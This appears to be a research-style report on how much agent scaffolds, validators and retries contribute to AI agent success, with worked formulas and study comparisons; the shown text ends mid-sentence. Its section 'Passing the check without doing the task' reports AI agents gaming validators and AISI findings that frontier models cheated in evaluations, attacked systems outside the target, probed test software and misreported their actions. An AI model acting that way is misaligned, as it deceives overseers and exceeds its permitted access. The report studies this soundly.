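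Even where pair effects are much smaller than the model's effect, they can be as large as the scaffold's. Pair and scaffold effects were equal in *MedicalHarness*, and Dan and colleagues attributed slightly more of the variation to the pair than to the scaffold. The case for scoring only pairs is therefore stronger against general claims about scaffolds than against general claims about models. A model that leads by a wide margin usually still leads when the scaffold changes, but concluding that a scaffold is better from tests on somebody else's model is much riskier.

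Results from other models can still help in choosing a scaffold. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues chose a scaffold for each of three models using the other two models' results on six benchmarks. The method picked OpenCode every time. That was the best choice for MiniMax and Kimi. For Qwen, OpenCode achieved 89% of the best available score on average, compared with 91% for Codex.

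## Why the studies reach different answers

Zambelli and Bulut can both be right because they measured different things. Zambelli measured how much one small model gained from a new scaffold, Forge, and found that it went from completing about half of its runs to nearly all of them. Bulut compared the spread between scaffolds with the spread between models, and attributed only 14% of the variation among coding agents to their scaffolds. Even people who agree on every score can disagree about the scaffold's share.

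### Dividing the credit

| | Minimal scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 80% |
| Strong model | 85% | 95% |

Suppose that improving both the scaffold and the model raises an agent's success rate from 20% to 95%, a gain of 75 points. A team that improves the scaffold first goes from 20% to 80%, so it credits the scaffold with 60 points and the model with the remaining 15. A team that switches to the strong model first goes from 20% to 85%, so it credits the model with 65 points and the scaffold with 10. The teams disagree because the scaffold and the strong model prevent many of the same failures. Their separate gains of 60 and 65 points add up to 50 more than the total gain, and each team credits this overlap to the change it made first.

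*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the same problem in forecasting, where analysts replace inputs one at a time and the credit depends on the order. One solution is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over every possible order. Here there are only two:

scaffold = (60 + 10) / 2 = 35 points

model = (15 + 65) / 2 = 40 points

According to *Compositional RL* (2026), this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The credits add up to the total gain, interchangeable contributors get equal credit, a contributor that never changes the result gets none, and credits from separate games add up when the games are combined. The rule divides credit fairly, but nobody in the example would gain 35 points by changing the scaffold. Someone who can only afford the weak model would gain 60, and a company that already pays for the strong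 one would gain 10.

The same method works for the components of a scaffold. Zambelli's ablation measured what each guardrail added when all the others were already in place. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) instead tested all 32 combinations of five components around an 8B model. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, tools raised the score by an average of 0.177 and planning lowered it by an average of 0.029. On 100 school mathematics problems, the best combination had three components and scored 43%, while all five together scored 24%.

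The scaffold's share of the gain also depends on the scale. Bulut uses log-odds, which stretch differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the total gain in the example is 4.33, and the scaffold accounts for 2.77 of it (64%) if it is added first and 1.21 (28%) if it is added second. In percentage points, its share was 80% or 13%. Measured by the relative reduction in failures, the full scaffold helps both models about equally, cutting the weak model's failures from 80% to 20%, a factor of four, and the strong model's from 15% to 5%, a factor of three. Staff who deal with the failures would probably see it this way.

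### Which models and scaffolds the study included

The share of variance attributed to the model or the scaffold depends on which models and scaffolds a study tests. The model will look unimportant if all the models tested are similar, and so will scaffolding if all the scaffolds are good. In their proposal for a Harness Card, Zhang and colleagues used similar models but very different scaffolds, and found that the scaffold accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model. They limit their argument to comparable models and don't claim that the ratio is universal. Dan and colleagues compared only working scaffolds and found much smaller gaps.

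Wang and colleagues show that, within the same set of runs, the choice of which models to include can change whether the model or the scaffold matters more. On questions about long patient histories, changing the scaffold produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model when they included all five models, but 1.45 times as much when they included only their three main models.

Similarly, the scaffold's share fell from 38% to 14% when Bulut restricted the SWE-bench analysis to crossed runs. The estimated variance between scaffolds fell only from 1.19 to 0.85, while the estimated variance between models rose from 1.66 to 5.11. If the model variance had stayed at 1.66, the scaffold's share would still have been about 30%. The crossed data are better evidence, but most of the drop comes from the higher estimate of variance between models.

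Pair effects also depend on the sample, because researchers measure them against the averages for the other models and scaffolds. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 4.6 points higher in Goose than the averages predicted, but only 1.9 points higher when the analysis left out another model, Qwen3.8.

Averaging over tasks can hide effects in the same way. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how safely models behave. The scaffold's average effect was small, but differences in its effect between benchmarks accounted for about three times as much variance as the average effect did.

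### What counts as no scaffold

Studies measure how much a scaffold adds from at least three different starting points. Zambelli's unguarded loop appears to have stopped at the first error. Many coding studies start from mini-SWE-agent, a minimal but working loop. Gundlach and colleagues mostly used a general-purpose agent, which already has tools and error handling.

Suppose the minimal scaffold in the invented example also stopped at the first error, and a working loop would score 65% with the weak model and 93% with the strong one. Compared with the working loop, the full scaffold adds 15 points to the weak model's score and 2 to the strong one's. Its Shapley credit drops from 35 points out of 75 to 8.5 out of 30, even though the full scaffold performs the same.

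Guo and colleagues collected published scores for Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Verified, which give an example of a gain from a working baseline. The model scored 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 72.7% in its developer's scaffold, but the scores come from separate reports, so other settings may have differed. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests as an intuition rather than a finding that success rises quickly with the first additions to a scaffold and then levels off. If that is right, studies that start from a broken loop will report the largest gains.

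*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* approaches the baseline differently, by asking which decisions the scaffold makes for the model. Its test is a simulated data service that returns trade records mixed with errors, duplicates and summary rows. The agent has to collect and clean the records. The paper defines three levels:

| Level | What the scaffold does | What the model does |
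|---|---|---|
| L0 | Retries, fetches every page, cleans the records and submits them | Fills in a template |
| L1 | Fetches the pages and writes the final file | Chooses whether to retry or skip after an error |
| L2 | Passes on tool calls and results | Everything else |

On the task with duplicates, seven models ranging from Llama 3.3 70B to Claude Fable 5 all submitted the same correct file at L0. At L2, four still got perfect scores, GPT-4o scored 0.4 out of 1, and GPT-4o mini and Llama scored zero. L1 was less informative because no model used the option to skip in any of 120 runs. Across five tasks at L2, average scores for eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974.

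A researcher who tested only at L0 would conclude that the choice of model makes no difference. That would be correct for a user with exactly this job, for whom the cheapest model would be the sensible choice. The user might not even need a model, since a script without one scored 96.8 out of 100 under the benchmark's original scoring, against 97.5 for Claude and Kimi. The L2 scores have a weakness too, because Llama's zero partly reflects trouble copying out a long list. It could fetch records but submitted an empty file. A score from either level is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the work the scaffold did.

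### Reruns and the largest gap

An agent's score also varies between identical runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two temperature settings. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a single run of each scaffold can't establish a two- or three-point difference between them.

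In the same experiment, some scaffold effects were far larger than the noise. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in a minimal scaffold and 34.9% in a fuller one called R2E-Gym. Qwen3-32B, with the temperature at zero, did better in R2E-Gym (22.3%) than in the minimal scaffold (16.4%).

Small studies are more likely to miss a scaffold effect than a model effect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that, on the task it studied, detecting a model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each version, while telling apart two agents that used the same model would take between 39 and 113. Researchers who ran each version 25 times might therefore detect the model's effect but miss the scaffold's, and wrongly conclude that the scaffold did not matter.

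Leaderboard results also vary because developers change a scaffold without changing its name. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that the gap between a model's best and worst scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified was typically 15.6 points, but repeated submissions listed under the same model and scaffold also differed by a median of 5.4 points. EPAM's three submissions of its agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. Their average is the 53% that Bulut reported for that pair. An apparent effect of pairing a particular model and scaffold may therefore partly reflect changes between versions of the scaffold.

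Quoting the largest gap among many creates a bias in the other direction. Suppose ten equally good scaffolds each get one run on 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The best and worst will differ by 4.6 points on average, by chance. With 100 tasks, the expected gap is about 10 points. Starace's 28 points and the nearly 48 points that Zhang and colleagues cite for o4-mini are too large to be chance alone, but each is the largest of several comparisons. They show how large the gap can be, but are weak evidence of what a developer should expect from changing scaffolds.

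The choice between a range and a variance also matters. *Coding Agents Have Converged* used the same leaderboard as Bulut but estimated that scaffold effects span 37.6 points and model effects 47.9. It concluded that the two are similar in size. Variance squares the differences, so a ratio of 0.78 between the ranges becomes roughly 0.61 between the variances. The estimate is also fragile because it fits 16 numbers to only 20 scores, so chance could easily have widened the ranges.

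### An experiment that would settle more

Existing studies already have many of the right features. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues used a crossed design with repeated attempts and matched resource limits. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) crossed five models with four scaffolds on three benchmarks and priced every combination on a common basis. But *When Agents Fail* used only general-purpose scaffolds, so it can't show how much of a gain like Forge's comes from replacing a loop that didn't work. A more decisive experiment would cover a wider range:

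| What varies | Levels |
|---|---|
| Model | Five, from about 8 billion parameters to the strongest available, spaced evenly in ability |
| Scaffold | A loop that stops at the first error; a working minimal loop; the same loop with validation and retries; an established product; an elaborate design with a planner and a reviewer |
| Task | 100 with a validator the agent can use, such as code with tests, and 100 without one, such as refunds |
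| Repeats | Five runs of every combination |

This comes to 25,000 runs, fewer than half the 52,168 in *When Agents Fail*. If reruns vary about as much as they did for Bjarnason and colleagues, the experiment could measure the difference between two scaffolds for one model to within about three points on these tasks.

Scaffolds are hard to compare on equal budgets because changing a scaffold can also change how much computation the agent uses. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that a small change to an agent's prompt improved most of its scores on two of three benchmarks but also used more tokens. The paper leaves open whether scaffolding helps through better use of information or through more computation. An experiment could separate the two by giving every scaffold the same spending limit and letting the minimal loop use any leftover money on further attempts. On tasks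 with a validator, the loop could submit the first attempt that passes. If the elaborate scaffold still performs better, its design must be contributing something beyond extra computation.

The middle scaffolds should differ by one component at a time. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proposes such a sequence, in which a fixed model first has no tools, then can run tests, then search, and finally write its own tools. The tasks must also make use of each component. When Wang and colleagues turned off summaries of old history in a test scaffold, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success on long browser tasks fell from 44% to about 5%, but its score on clinical calculations hardly changed.

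Researchers should record separately whether a run produced an answer and whether that answer was right. On two of Wang and colleagues' four kinds of task, the share of runs that produced an answer differed between scaffolds by up to 54 points. On questions that every scaffold answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. To avoid choosing the largest gap after the fact, researchers could pick each model's best scaffold on half the tasks and report its advantage on the other half, much as *Harness-Bench* does.

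The three views predict different results. If Zambelli is right, adding validation and retries to the working loop should bring the small model close to the strongest one, and should improve it more than replacing the broken loop does. If the model accounts for most of the result, the differences between scaffolds should nearly disappear once the analysis leaves out the broken loop, at least for the stronger models. If only model-scaffold pairs can be scored, different models should do best with different scaffolds on the first half of the tasks, and each model's best scaffold should still be its best on the second half.

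## Which failures validation and retries can remove

Validation and retries can close the gap between a small model and a strong one only for failures that a program can detect and that another attempt would avoid. Malformed tool calls usually meet both conditions. A refund for the wrong item may meet neither, because the request looks like any other, and a model that misread the policy once will probably misread it again. For this reason, gains on short, structured workflows may not carry over to open-ended work.

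### The retry formula

Suppose a model gets a step right with probability p on each attempt, a validator catches a share d of the failures, and the scaffold allows k attempts. Each attempt then ends in one of three ways:

- The result is right and the validator accepts it, with probability p.
- The result is wrong and the validator rejects it, with probability (1 − p)d, so the model tries again.
- The result is wrong and the validator accepts it, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), so the error stays.

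The step ends correctly on the second attempt with probability (1 − p)d × p, on the third with probability ((1 − p)d)² × p, and so on. Adding up all k terms gives

P(step ends correctly) = p × (1 − ((1 − p)d)^k) / (1 − (1 − p)d)

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, that the validator never rejects a correct result and that a rejected attempt does no damage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a more general version that also covers validators that reject correct results.

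With a 90% success rate per attempt and three attempts per step, the results are:

| Share of failures caught (d) | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 59% |
| 50% | 94.7% | 76% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 94% |
| 100% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

Extra attempts can't make up for a weak validator. If the validator catches half the failures, allowing unlimited attempts instead of three raises the five-step success rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. Only one step in 8,000 fails validation on all three attempts, and nearly all the other failures are wrong results that the validator accepted.

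Forge's main result is that an 8B model went from 53% to 99.3% with guardrails. By the same formula, the guardrails would have to catch about 99% of the model's failures to achieve this. That is plausible for Forge's test, where the ablation suggests that most failures were mechanical, but it would be remarkable for most other kinds of task.

In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) reports a rare measurement of d in a commercial agent, a spreadsheet editor made by Dastidar's company, Leni. The scaffold recalculates each finished workbook in a separate program, and a small trained model compares the values with the user's request. Over 397 tasks, this validator caught 8 of 40 errors and raised no false alarms, and the agent repaired 6 of the 8. At that 20% detection rate, completion in the five-step example would rise only from 59% to 65%.

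Leni's full system scored 11 points above a leaderboard result for its main model. The validator contributed 1.5 of those points, and the prompts and the rest of the scaffold contributed the other 9.5. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different test runs, but this doesn't affect the count of repaired errors.

Many validators also reject correct work. Iyengar found that when an agent had one attempt to fix a software bug, using a model as a validator lowered the share of successful fixes from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the validator rejected good fixes and the agent could not try again. The best policy was no validator for one attempt, a lenient validator for two attempts, and a stricter one for four or more.

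A retry can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a validator flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong. Retries fixed 58 of those but made 50 of the 67 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of eight correct answers. The validator was fairly accurate, but the model could seldom fix a wrong answer on a second attempt.

### When the same step keeps failing

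Independence is the least realistic of the formula's assumptions. Suppose a model always gets certain steps wrong, and each step has a 5% chance of being one of them. Even with a perfect validator and any number of retries, a five-step task succeeds only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time. The validator is still useful, because the other 23% of tasks stop with a visible error instead of ending in a wrong refund.

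Iyengar shows the same effect on MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, succeeds on 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard for it, it would solve about 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) treats repeated attempts at a problem as a cluster, as a survey statistician might treat people from the same household. If the correlation between two attempts is ρ, then n attempts are worth

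n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.906 between a small model's errors on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Thirty attempts were therefore worth only 1.1 independent ones.

A second agent may not help much either. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested two agents built on the same model, which failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent, so the second agent succeeded on only about 8% of the missions that the first one failed. Using different models weakened this correlation but didn't remove it.

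There are some tasks that almost no combination of model and scaffold can solve. Iyengar collected results for 175 agents on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found 26 tasks that none of the agents had solved.

### Why more attempts can produce more wrong results

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that incomplete tests limit how closely a weak model can match a strong one by writing programs until one passes. They used HumanEval's original tests as the validator, then checked the accepted programs against a much larger set. One accepted program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed.

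The weaker the model, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts still couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

Later retries are also more likely to let a wrong result through. Across many steps, the easy ones pass early, so later attempts go mostly to hard steps, where the model is more likely to be wrong. For any single step with a fixed success rate, the chance of accepting a wrong result is the same on every attempt. If the model can't do a step at all and the validator misses 10% of wrong results, the chance that one gets through is 10% after one attempt, 27% after three and 65% after ten. *Bounded Loops* (2026) gives the general formula, 1 − (1 − α)^m, where α is the chance of a false acceptance per attempt and m is the number of attempts.

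*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in mathematics. Its validator checked only whether the final answer matched the reference. Three mathematicians with doctorates then examined 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups of problems. They judged 28% of the solutions unsound for problems where the first pass came within two attempts, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Some of the unsound solutions reached the right number by faulty reasoning, which matters less to a user who only needs the number.

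How many attempts to allow therefore depends on how much harm an error does. If a wrong result does four times as much harm as a right one does good, accepting results is worthwhile only when more than 80% of them are right. At that ratio, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if the attempts were free. When errors were more harmful than that, it was sometimes best not to use the model at all.

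Stronger models make fewer errors, but a fixed set of tests catches a smaller share of those errors. Iyengar reports that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A developer who switches to a better model therefore can't assume the old value of d still applies.

### Adding more validators

Adding a second or third validator helps if each catches errors that the others miss. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates how much of this benefit disappears when validators tend to miss the same errors. In one example, half of the results are wrong before validation, and each validator misses 30% of the wrong ones. If five validators err independently and a result must pass all of them, 0.2% of the accepted results are wrong. That share rises to 4.7% if the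 validators' verdicts have a correlation of 0.3.

Some errors will also remain no matter how many similar validators are added. If 10% of the wrong results in this example pass every such check, about 9% of the accepted results will still be wrong. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but results from real validators are consistent with it.

Iyengar tested eight language models as judges of mathematics answers and found that at least six accepted a third of the wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict increased the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change reduced false acceptances by a quarter and added up to 4.8 points to the final score. Extra judges can help, but a developer has to test them on the specific task.

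Validators do worst when they share the model's misunderstanding. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied programming tasks that rested on a false premise and used model-written tests to choose between programs. Raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 hardly reduced the wrong choices, because the added tests also missed the cases that would have exposed the premise. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that, on questions about medical images, every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer it had written itself, even though the prompt didn't say who wrote it.

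When Dastidar replaced Leni's small trained validator with the large model that had edited the spreadsheet, the number of repaired tasks fell from six to two. This result comes from a single run, and the trained validator was also a specialist, so its independence from the editing model may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result supports Han's advice to look for a different kind of evidence, such as a tool or another family of models, before adding more checks of the same kind.

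### Passing the check without doing the task

The wrong results so far have been accidents, but an agent that learns why the validator rejected its work can try to satisfy the validator instead of doing the task. Suppose the shop's scaffold rejects any return without a field confirming that the customer agreed. After one rejection, the model could fill in "yes" without asking Davis. *Bounded Loops* warns that the chance of a false acceptance may rise from one attempt to the next for this reason, which would make the formula above too optimistic.

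*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, documents attempts of this kind by leading models. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, within stated rules. A matching string doesn't show how the model obtained it. Some models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, or probed the testing software for the answer.

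Every model AISI tested tried to cheat in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These figures include failed attempts. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and believes no successful cheating has inflated its published results.

In the most extreme case, a mistake in the test made one task impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's own systems. Any scaffold with retries can create the same problem, because if the model can't do a step and the scaffold keeps retrying it, the model can pass validation only by bypassing the check.

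The institute found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat, and attributes the differences largely to training. But it expects more capable models to find methods that are harder to detect. Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor safeguard, because models didn't reliably report what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. The institute relied on a second model to review the full record of actions, and on manual checks. A scaffold can similarly validate the agent's steps as well as its result, and it can keep the tests where the agent can't read or change them.

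### A million steps without an error

The strongest evidence for what a scaffold can achieve comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The scaffold completed all of them correctly using gpt-4.1-mini, a relatively small model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

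Each query covered a single move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the disks' current position and the previous move. The model wrote the next move and the new position. Because the model never saw the rest of the history, it avoided the build-up of past mistakes that Sinha and colleagues observed.

The scaffold had no outside validator and relied on voting. It queried the model repeatedly about the same move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same alternative. The right answer then wins with probability

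p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

where p is the chance that a single vote is right and k is the required lead. If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, a model without voting would make about 1,000 errors in a million moves. With a lead of three, the chance of an error falls to about one in a billion per move, so the whole puzzle has a 99.9% chance of success.

This depends on votes failing independently, which the researchers tested. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. They also threw away any answer that was misformatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers often came from confused reasoning. When they repaired the format instead, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves. Forge's rescue parsing repairs formats too, but the errors it handles mostly reflect a model's training, not confused reasoning.

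The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The researchers supplied a known strategy, and the task was already divided into small steps of the same kind. A short description of the disks contained everything the model needed. Under the strategy, each position had one correct next move, so a program could compare votes by exact match. The researchers describe their result as a test of execution and leave tasks where the model has to find the strategy itself to future work. In an early trial on multiplying large numbers, the model also divided up the work, and the results were promising.

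Voting helps much less when the most common answer is wrong. On the MATH problems, the accuracy of a majority vote over Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers stayed near 43%, according to Iyengar, even when the pool of attempts contained a correct answer to 98% of the problems. The million-step result shows that a scaffold can make a model follow a known procedure almost perfectly, but it is much weaker evidence that a scaffold can make a model reliable when a customer's case isn't covered by the procedure.

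### What a validator can check

| Type of check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format rules | Missing fields, invented tool names | A well-formed request for the wrong item |
| Errors from tools | A card that isn't on the customer's profile | An action that the software allows but the policy forbids |
| Tests and recalculation | Wrong output on the cases tried | Errors in other cases |
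| Formal proof checker | Any invalid step in a proof | A theorem that doesn't express what the user meant |
| Judgement by a model | Errors that the judge recognises | Errors that look plausible to the judge |

Format violations and tool errors are easy to check for, and a retry often fixes them. But these checks cover only part of the refund task, because many of the wrong tool arguments Yao and colleagues found in GPT-4o's failed runs would pass a format check.

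Tests catch more, but only the failures that someone thought to test for. Automatic checks of web tasks also miss failures. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared the checkers built into three sets of web tasks with its own, more careful validator. The built-in checkers passed more than 20% of the runs that the new validator marked as failures.

Proof checkers are the exception, as Stroebl and colleagues point out, because they never accept an invalid proof. If a checker rejects a valid proof, perhaps because it ran out of time, the model only has to try again. A scaffold can therefore let the model keep trying as long as the budget lasts.

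Having another model judge the output is the weakest of these checks. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on validators, reports that one model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a set of math problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Such judges are also easy to exploit. Single symbols or stock opening phrases raised Llama-3-70B's false acceptance rate to 80.6% on average.

A model's judgement can still be useful for a narrow check. Before Leni answers a question, it checks whether the question relies on a made-up method or concept. With Claude Opus 4.6, this check raised the number of such questions Leni correctly rejected from 87 to 97 out of 100, and Leni refused none of 100 difficult but legitimate ones. Other models did the scoring, and Dastidar notes that the legitimate questions weren't written to look suspicious.

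Most open-ended work combines parts a program can check with parts it can't. If an agent writes a market report, a program can confirm that the links work and the totals add up, but it can't determine whether the conclusion is sensible. The gains from structured tasks should carry over to failures like broken links and wrong totals, but mostly not to poor conclusions. A developer can estimate the share of checkable failures by collecting a few dozen of the agent's failures and counting how many a practical check would have caught. Iyengar extended this approach by using a small labelled sample to decide how many attempts and checks to run, and came within 0.8 points of the best possible choice on each benchmark.

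### Steps that cannot be undone

The retry formula assumes that a rejected attempt does no harm. This is reasonable if the validator checks a refund request before the scaffold sends it, but not if the check happens after the refund has gone through.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) analyses chains of steps in which the scaffold keeps the first result that passes and can't go back. If each attempt has a chance ρ of rejection, and a share α of accepted results are wrong, then a step with R attempts succeeds with probability

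(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)

More attempts increase the first factor but don't change the second. If the model is right 90% of the time and the validator catches 90% of failures, about 11 of every 1,000 completed payments would be wrong, however many attempts the scaffold allows.

Retries can also cause errors. If the payment system issues a refund but its confirmation gets lost, the scaffold records a failure, and a second attempt pays Davis again. To prevent this, a scaffold can attach a unique reference to each refund and reuse it on every retry, provided the payment system ignores requests with a reference it has already processed. Otherwise, the scaffold should check the refund's status before trying again.

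For payments, a stricter validator may be worth having even if it rejects some correct requests. Suppose it catches 99% of failures but also rejects 10% of correct requests. Wrong payments would fall from 11 to about 1 in every 1,000. If attempts were independent, fewer than 1% of refunds would fail three times and go to staff. The real share would probably be higher, because a correct but unusual request is likely to fail the same check each time.

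## Whether scaffolding matters less as models improve

Stronger models make fewer of the mistakes that validators and retries catch, so scaffolds may matter less with each generation. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (leehanchung, 2026) predicts that almost all of today's scaffold code, including retry policies, planning loops and context compaction, will "dissolve into the next generation of models". In *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, McAteer (2026) expects engineers to keep deleting scaffold code as models learn to do its work themselves. Eventually the scaffold would mainly help people decide where to focus.

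Other developers expect better models to make better use of elaborate scaffolds. Planners and reviewers are of little use when models can't follow plans or recognise mistakes. An engineer at Anthropic who builds long-running coding agents accepts that some problems disappear with a new model, but argues that better models also make harder tasks possible, and that those tasks create new uses for scaffolding.

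The two predictions conflict only if they concern the same tasks. A scaffold could stop helping with small bug fixes and start helping with whole applications, and the evidence so far roughly fits this pattern.

### The narrowing lead on software bugs

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, tracks SWE-bench results for the strongest model in a simple ReAct loop and the strongest model in the best scaffold built by outside developers. Historically, a new model in the simple loop didn't match the best agent of the previous generation. The gap between the two setups was widest in late 2024, when scaffolding gave "an almost 40% increase in average success rate", and has since narrowed.

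That phrase probably means 40% more successes rather than a lead of 40 percentage points. EPAM's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of the time, solved at most 63% of SWE-bench Verified. If the institute's tasks were similar, a 40-point lead would put the simple loop at about 23%. That looks too low, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, scored 53% in mini-SWE-agent. A 40% relative increase would put the simple loop at about 45%, for a lead of 18 points.

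The institute doubts that the narrowing reflects a lasting trend. Developers need time to build a good scaffold for a new model, but anyone can run the model in a simple loop on release day, so the most recent measurements may understate the gap. The benchmark may also be close to saturation, and when scores are near 100%, a scaffold that prevents the same share of failures adds fewer points.

Leaderboard figures in *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allow a rough check for this ceiling effect. Replacing mini-SWE-agent with the fuller OpenHands scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 52.8% to 66.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 64.9% to 70.4%. OpenHands prevented 29% of the older model's failures but only 16% of the newer one's. Another scaffold, SWE-agent, prevented 20% of the older model's failures and 12% of the newer one's. The ceiling doesn't explain these declines,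 though each score is a single leaderboard entry, and repeated submissions of the same agent often differ by about five points.

Hu and colleagues also ran their own comparison on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, with extended reasoning switched off. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 percentage points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. Among DeepSeek's models, OpenCode helped the weakest very little and those in the middle more. It hardly helped the strongest, which scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% with mini-SWE-agent. Both scores are far below 100%, so the small gap isn't a ceiling effect. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model has to be fairly capable to use a complex scaffold, but that a very capable one can solve many of these tasks without it.

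Ramp, a financial software company, ran coding models in their makers' scaffolds and in a generic scaffold with only a command line. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) compared how many points 13 models lost when moved from their makers' scaffolds to the generic one with their scores on a general intelligence index. The stronger models tended to lose less. Claude Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 points and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4, while the much weaker GPT-6 Luna lost 9.8.

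This is weak evidence. The trend just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and the index explains only 30% of the variation in losses. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have nearly the same index score, yet Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. The losses also depend on how good each company's own scaffold is, so they don't isolate how much each model depends on scaffolding.

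### When extra scaffolding stops paying

In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, Jain (2026) tested extra scaffolding on a task that a strong model could already do. Agents had to build a web service that searches for products and handles failures in the systems it depends on. Some received only a written brief, while others also received formal specifications, worked examples and tools that tested their code as they wrote it. Jain accepted a service only if it started and passed 178 tests that the agents had never seen.

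GPT-6 Sol, running in Codex, succeeded in all ten runs both with and without the additions. With them, it used 10.5 times as many tokens, took nearly three times as long and cost about $2.68 per run instead of $0.41. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna succeeded in three of ten runs without the additions and in all ten with them. With the additions, Luna cost $0.27 per run, a third less than Sol without them.

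Luna's improvement is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the experiment can't show whether the tests or the extra information caused it. Sol's result is harder to generalise, because Sol had no failures for the scaffold to prevent and ten successes are too few to show that it never fails. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would pass ten runs in a row about one time in nine.

*Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, recommends measuring how much an agent's results vary before building scaffolding around it. A developer who drops the extra scaffolding for Sol would still need those 178 tests to know that the service works.

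*Freehand* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that scaffolding can hold strong models back. It calls fixed instructions, specialised tools and automatic compaction a "crutch" for weaker models and a "cage" for the strongest. The paper's scaffold, also called Freehand, gives the model a command line and a prompt of about 200 words. The model sets its own time limits, edits its own history and can check how much time, money and context it has used. In all 11 settings tested with leading models, Freehand outscored the scaffold supplied by the model's maker, by 5.1 points on average and at 49% lower cost. With lower-tier models, the makers' scaffolds did better.

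The reversal supports the idea that strong models need fewer decisions made for them. But the developers were testing their own scaffold, and their result also implies that the choice of scaffold still matters for leading models. Freehand also beat another command-line scaffold that fixed the workflow and time limits in advance. "Less scaffolding" here means that the scaffold leaves more choices to the model, but it still has to make those choices available.

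A smaller experiment found no steady relationship between a model's strength and the amount of instruction that suits it. Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, gave six models 24 file-handling tasks with light, moderate or strict instructions. The results for three of them show how much the best choice varied:

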